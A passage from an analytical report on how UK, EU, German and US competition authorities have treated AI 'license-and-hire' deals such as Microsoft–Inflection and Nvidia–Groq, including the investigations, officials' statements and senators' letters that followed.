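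The CMA did not accept the argument that each employee had taken a separate offer either, because all the offers depended on Inflection first signing the waiver, and the "economic reality" was that the core of the team had moved. It also noted that Inflection's new staff had needed help from their predecessors under the transition agreement.

The CMA's reasoning is convincing on the team but weaker on size. Inflection's UK revenue was too low for the deal to qualify for review, so the CMA used an alternative test, which requires that the merging businesses together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK and that the merger increase that share. It counted visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and calculated a combined share of 60–70 percent, of which Inflection contributed no more than 5 percentage points. But it counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's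 influence over OpenAI, while saying in the same decision that its separate investigation of that partnership had reached no view. Without ChatGPT, the combined share might well have been below 25 percent. Microsoft had little reason to contest this because the CMA cleared the deal.

The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Pi, Inflection's chatbot, was a weak competitor. A realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition would have been enough to open a deeper investigation, but the CMA found none at this first stage. Pi had a very small share of visits and, unlike many rivals, had failed to increase its users or keep them. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, meaning a friendlier and more sympathetic manner. Competitors told the CMA that they did not see this as a serious threat and could have copied it if users had wanted it. Inflection's plans to sell its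 models to companies were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers found the models more attractive than established ones.

The CMA's account of Pi's position in early 2024 differs from Inflection's reputation, but it deserves more weight because the CMA had internal documents from both companies and evidence from competitors. *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7’s Predictive Framework* (2026), an article published by the National Association of Attorneys General, says people saw Inflection as "a formidable early entrant in the AI race", but that describes what investors hoped for in 2023.

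The CMA's findings would also be awkward for the FTC, because an American case under Section 7 would involve the same chatbot and probably many of the same documents. The FTC's best way to avoid this problem might be to focus on the labor market, since the CMA examined only chatbots and the underlying AI models, not competition to employ engineers.

### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission normally reviews only mergers above certain revenue thresholds, but Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows member states to refer smaller ones to it. Seven states asked it to review the Inflection deal. On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that a state cannot refer a merger it has no power to review under its own law. All seven withdrew their requests before the Commission's deadline of September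 19, according to the Commission statement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that it could not examine the deal because the deal fell below Dutch thresholds.

The Commission therefore took no decision. It did give an opinion, however, which a Reuters report carried by XM quotes. It regarded the agreements as "a structural change in the market that amounts to a concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger, because what remained of Inflection would turn to a different activity, its AI studio. Microsoft had told the CMA that the studio had been Inflection's business all along. Microsoft disputed the label in Brussels too. It informed the Commission of the deal under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to report planned concentrations involving digital services, but made clear that it did not think this was one, according to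 Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*

The Commission's opinion has limited value as a precedent because it came without a decision. Microsoft had no ruling to appeal, and the Commission never had to defend its reasoning in court.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took up Microsoft's deal with Inflection after the Commission dropped it. Until then, the authority had not thought it could review hiring under merger law, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025). It changed its mind after reading Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and Inflection's shareholders. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (November 29, 2024), the Bundeskartellamt concluded that the hiring, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, was a "de facto takeover". Its president,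 Andreas Mundt, said such deals transfer a company's competitive potential to the buyer through the company's skilled employees.

German merger law can apply to a deal for a start-up with little revenue if the buyer pays more than €400 million. Germany's competition authority found that Microsoft had paid more than that for the Inflection deal. This is the closest to an official figure available, and it is consistent with the $650 million reported in the press. But the start-up must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users. The authority closed the case without considering harm to competition.

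Mundt has since suggested lowering the price threshold to €300 million and counting a company's possible future activities in Germany as well as its current ones, according to LexBlog. The second change would matter more for a deal like Inflection's, which met the existing price threshold but not the requirement for business in Germany.

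## How US agencies have treated these deals since January 2025

The deals grew much larger after Khan and Kanter left office. The three license-and-hire deals of 2024 were worth less than $4 billion in total, while three comparable deals in 2025 had announced prices totaling more than $36 billion. By early 2026, President Trump's appointees were giving much the same warning as their predecessors and blaming them for the problem.

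### The deals of 2025

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares and labels data for training AI models. Meta also hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new research lab. Journalists and senators group this deal with the others, but it differs legally because Meta bought shares. Section 7 expressly covers stock purchases, so the government would not have to prove that a team or a license is an asset. For share purchases, however, the filing duty applies only to voting shares, so a buyer that takes nonvoting shares can skip the filing whatever the price.

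A letter to both agencies, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), describes what happened at Scale AI afterwards. Within weeks, the company cut 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, and many others cut ties because they now saw Scale AI as part of a competitor. These customers lost a neutral supplier, whereas Inflection's rivals had lost very little when its team moved to Microsoft. Losing a neutral supplier is a more familiar kind of antitrust complaint, although Scale AI's customers chose to leave.

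Google's deal with Windsurf in July 2025 closely followed the 2024 pattern. For $2.4 billion, Google took a nonexclusive license to Windsurf's AI coding assistant and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and its research and development team. Cognition, a competing AI coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf the same month, which would make harm harder to prove than if Windsurf had closed.

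The largest deal came in December 2025, when Nvidia took a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Nvidia dominates the market for chips used to train AI models, while Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained models. Kwon (2026) reports in the Korean news article *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"* that 150 to 200 engineers moved.

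Most accounts put the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $20 billion, but Nvidia's annual filing gives $17 billion: $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Kwon reports that shareholders who later sued over the deal explain the difference by saying Nvidia paid Groq about $17 billion for the license and gave about $3 billion in Nvidia stock to some of Groq's executives and employees.

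In the same filing, Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset. Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business. Nvidia seems to have decided, for accounting purposes, that it had acquired a business and that the technology made up only about 15 percent of that business's value.

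In public, an Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company had acquired Groq and called the start-up "a separate and independent business", according to Catenaa. Nvidia can defend both this denial and its accounts, because a company can acquire part of a business without buying the firm that owned it, and accountants and antitrust lawyers define an acquisition differently. Still, the accounts would help the government argue that Nvidia was paying mainly for something other than a license. Officials had no comparable public figures for the 2024 deals.

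Groq was also stronger than any of the 2024 start-ups. ProMarket points out that investors had valued it at about $7 billion a few months earlier, more than Inflection, Adept and Character.AI combined. Groq was in its tenth year, expected $500 million in revenue and reportedly had no plans to sell. The government could not dismiss it as a failing firm, and Nvidia could not easily argue, as Microsoft had, that it had hired people from a company with few customers.

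Groq was still tiny beside Nvidia. Its expected revenue was about a quarter of one percent of the $193.7 billion that Nvidia's data center business took in during the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. An antitrust case would have to rest on what Groq might have become. Kazimirov saw the same difficulty in the 2024 deals, though the evidence is better in Groq's case.

Nvidia has since announced that Nvidia Groq 3 LPX, a product built for inference, is in full production. This suggests that Groq's work continued inside Nvidia, and similar continuity was the CMA's main reason for treating the Inflection deal as a merger. But it also makes it hard to argue that Nvidia did the deal to keep Groq's technology off the market.

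### What the new officials said

In a Bloomberg Television interview on January 16, 2026, Ferguson said the FTC was starting to examine acqui-hires, in which a company hires a start-up's employees instead of buying the start-up. The aim was "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Khan had said almost the same in Chicago two years earlier, but about investments and partnerships in general.

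He also said that the FTC was only "beginning" to examine these deals, even though it had sent subpoenas to Microsoft and Inflection 19 months earlier. He may have meant the newer deals or a broader look at the practice, or the 2024 inquiries may have lapsed.

Ferguson also raised the possibility of guidance, which Khan and Kanter had not done in their 2024 remarks on these deals. In *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), WilmerHale told clients to consider whether to comment on a draft and to prepare for questions about deals they had closed, including whether a deal should have been reported and whether it had killed or marginalized a young rival. Clear guidance would supply the rules that Fridman finds missing and make later cases easier to bring.

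Mark Meador, the other Republican commissioner, was more concerned with competition than with filing. He pointed to research suggesting that large companies can use talent acquisitions to neutralize young competitors, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Kanter had compared engineers to steel, a raw material that companies compete for. Meador's point goes further, since a company might hire engineers to keep them from a rival even if it has little use for them. That is close to the version of the "talent hoarding" theory that seems most promising under Section 7.

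Two FTC officials went further than Khan or Kanter had. On March 19, a senior antitrust staffer argued that license-and-hire deals clearly involve acquiring assets covered by antitrust law (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026).

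The government would have to prove both points in a case under the avoidance rule. Kanter had said only what the agencies would do if a deal was the same as a merger in substance, while the FTC staffer said that the substance was the same. But officials' remarks at conferences do not bind a court or even the commission. "Solely" is also hard to defend, since there are other reasons to choose these deals: they are faster than mergers and leave unwanted liabilities behind.

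Private lawyers have not accepted the staffer's view. Goodwin writes that many of the deals need no filing because a nonexclusive license combined with employment terms falls outside the categories that the HSR Act covers. But it also says that the question is unsettled, which is the safer conclusion.

The new officials also treat these deals as partly a labor issue, as Khan did. Proskauer, another law firm, interprets the FTC's early 2026 speeches on acqui-hires as part of a wider strategy on competition for workers. Khan's successors face a tension like the one she faced in supporting a ban on noncompete clauses, because any rule strict enough to deter license-and-hire deals could also discourage companies from offering engineers better jobs.

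In June, Ferguson told MLex that the FTC now learns of these deals earlier. If so, this may matter more than the change in wording, because the agency could go to court before the engineers move. Earlier knowledge is still a poor substitute for a filing, which requires the companies to wait.

### The dispute over what caused the structure

In the same January interview, Ferguson acknowledged that these structures had become common partly because the previous administration was hostile to acquisitions, Goodwin reports. Khan had replied to similar criticism in 2024 by saying that the agencies received up to 3,000 merger filings a year and took a second look at about 2 percent of them, or roughly 60 deals. Her figures are evidence against the charge that she was stopping mergers across the economy, but they don't show how likely the agencies were to challenge Google or Microsoft for buying an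 AI start-up. Most of the 3,000 deals had nothing in common with such a purchase, and Khan herself had said that the risk lay in selling to a monopolist.

Ferguson's explanation has a different problem, because the deals grew even though the agencies became friendlier to mergers. According to Goodwin, officials resumed settling merger cases by negotiation, which the previous administration had largely refused to do. Palo Alto Networks bought CyberArk, another security company, for $25 billion without a US challenge. The Justice Department approved the merger of the picture agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock without conditions. In 2026 the department also introduced a narrower form of the "second request", the demand for more information that prolongs a merger review. Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* calls this commercially friendly and a departure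 from the previous administration's position.

Companies kept making license-and-hire deals in 2025, which suggests that fear of Khan and Kanter was not the main reason for avoiding ordinary acquisitions. Google made its second such deal within six months of Khan's departure, for nearly as much as its first. Nvidia then made one about seven times as large as any from 2024.

The growth in dollars is weak evidence by itself, because the prices of AI companies were rising quickly. Some buyers also had their own reasons to avoid review, even under a more relaxed general policy toward mergers. When Meta invested in Scale AI, it was waiting for a judge to rule on the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and it did not win that case until November 2025. Google had lost two monopoly cases, and the new administration was pressing for strong remedies in both.

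Paperwork may also have played a small part. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a much longer HSR form, under a rule the previous administration had finished in its closing weeks. A federal court in Texas vacated the rule on February 12, 2026. According to Goodwin, the court held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not adequately justified the new requirements. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and by March companies were using the old form again.

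All three 2025 deals took place during the year the longer form was in force. But the cost of filling in a form is trivial compared with $2.4 billion or $17 billion, and the ruling did not change which deals companies must report. The ruling may affect license-and-hire deals mainly indirectly, by leading to a new form. The FTC considers the old one inadequate for modern transactions, and it and the Justice Department asked for public comments by late May on what should replace it. A new rulemaking would let the agencies address these deal structures, though neither has committed to doing so.

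Ferguson is probably right that enforcement from 2021 to 2024 helped make license-and-hire deals popular, but that enforcement cannot explain why companies kept using them. By 2025, companies had seen several such deals close within days without penalty, which would be reason enough to continue under any administration. American Action Forum blames the Biden administration's "overly zealous" enforcement but accepts that some action may be necessary to preserve competition.

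### The Groq investigation and the senators' letters

The Justice Department has gone furthest with Nvidia. On September 9, 2026, the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to Reuters' summary of that account, *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the department opened the investigation shortly after Nvidia announced the deal in December 2025 and has sent the company a formal request for information. The department could reportedly seek a fine but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal.

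The department was therefore probably already investigating when Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to both agencies on February 4. The senators called the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. They also wrote that an earlier letter, from July 2024, had prompted the FTC's inquiry into Adept. This is possible, since the press reported the inquiry five days after that letter, but the timing is the only evidence for it.

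Their legal argument relies heavily on the avoidance rule, but when they quote it, they replace its reference to the HSR Act with "[antitrust law]". This makes the rule look broader than it is, since a missed filing does not by itself show that the Groq deal was anticompetitive.

Warren and Blumenthal made a better argument in a letter to Nvidia that Senator Warren's office (2026) announced on March 23. They argued that other companies will now pay much less for a license to Groq's technology, because Groq's key engineers have gone to Nvidia and Groq will find it harder to keep improving its chips. Nvidia's license would then be nonexclusive only on paper, which is close to the agencies' own category of licenses that are "exclusive in fact". The government could test this by asking whether anyone else has licensed Groq's technology since the deal.

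Nvidia replied to the September report by calling Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, notes that this reply defends the result of the deal but does not explain why Nvidia chose the structure. She expects the government to struggle, because the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a nonexclusive license does not transfer control. That overstates the obstacle, since Section 7 and the HSR Act also cover purchases of assets.

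A private lawsuit may help answer the question of motive. On October 2, two former Groq engineers who held stock in the company sued in Delaware. According to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, they accuse Groq's directors and a former officer of handing its technology and workforce to Nvidia without a shareholder vote or a proper effort to get the best price. Kwon reports that they also say paying for the deal as a license created a tax burden, and that ordinary shareholders lost billions of dollars. Groq says the suit is baseless and that the deal brought its investors and employees considerable value.

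The suit concerns directors' duties, so the plaintiffs do not need to show harm to competition. But if the deal's structure did cost Groq's shareholders billions, its negotiators must have wanted something that an ordinary sale would not have given them. They may have wanted to avoid a merger review or a shareholder vote. The second motive would weaken the government's case under the avoidance rule. Documents from the lawsuit could show which mattered more.

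Gail Slater, the first head of the Antitrust Division in Trump's second term, announced on February 12 that she was leaving, less than a year after taking office. Goodwin mentions reports of friction with the rest of the administration over particular cases, and advises companies that people outside the agencies may influence decisions on politically prominent deals. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that a later head of the Division has also left. The Groq investigation continued after Slater's departure, but the person who opened it may not be the one who decides whether to sue.

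A fine alone would matter little to Nvidia. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle the best recent case under the avoidance rule. Nvidia's net income in its last fiscal year was $120.1 billion, or more than $5 million every half hour. A finding that the Groq deal required a filing would matter more, because every later buyer would have to take it into account.

No such finding had appeared by early December 2026. Goodwin wrote at midyear that US agencies had taken no enforcement action over any of these deals, which still seems true. Neither agency has publicly announced a lawsuit, a settlement or the guidance that Ferguson raised in January. Goodwin infers that the agencies may consider a case difficult without evidence of deliberate avoidance. Leadership changes and the usual slow pace of investigations could explain the delay equally well, at least for Groq, but they are less convincing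 explanations for Inflection because the FTC sent its subpoenas in 2024.
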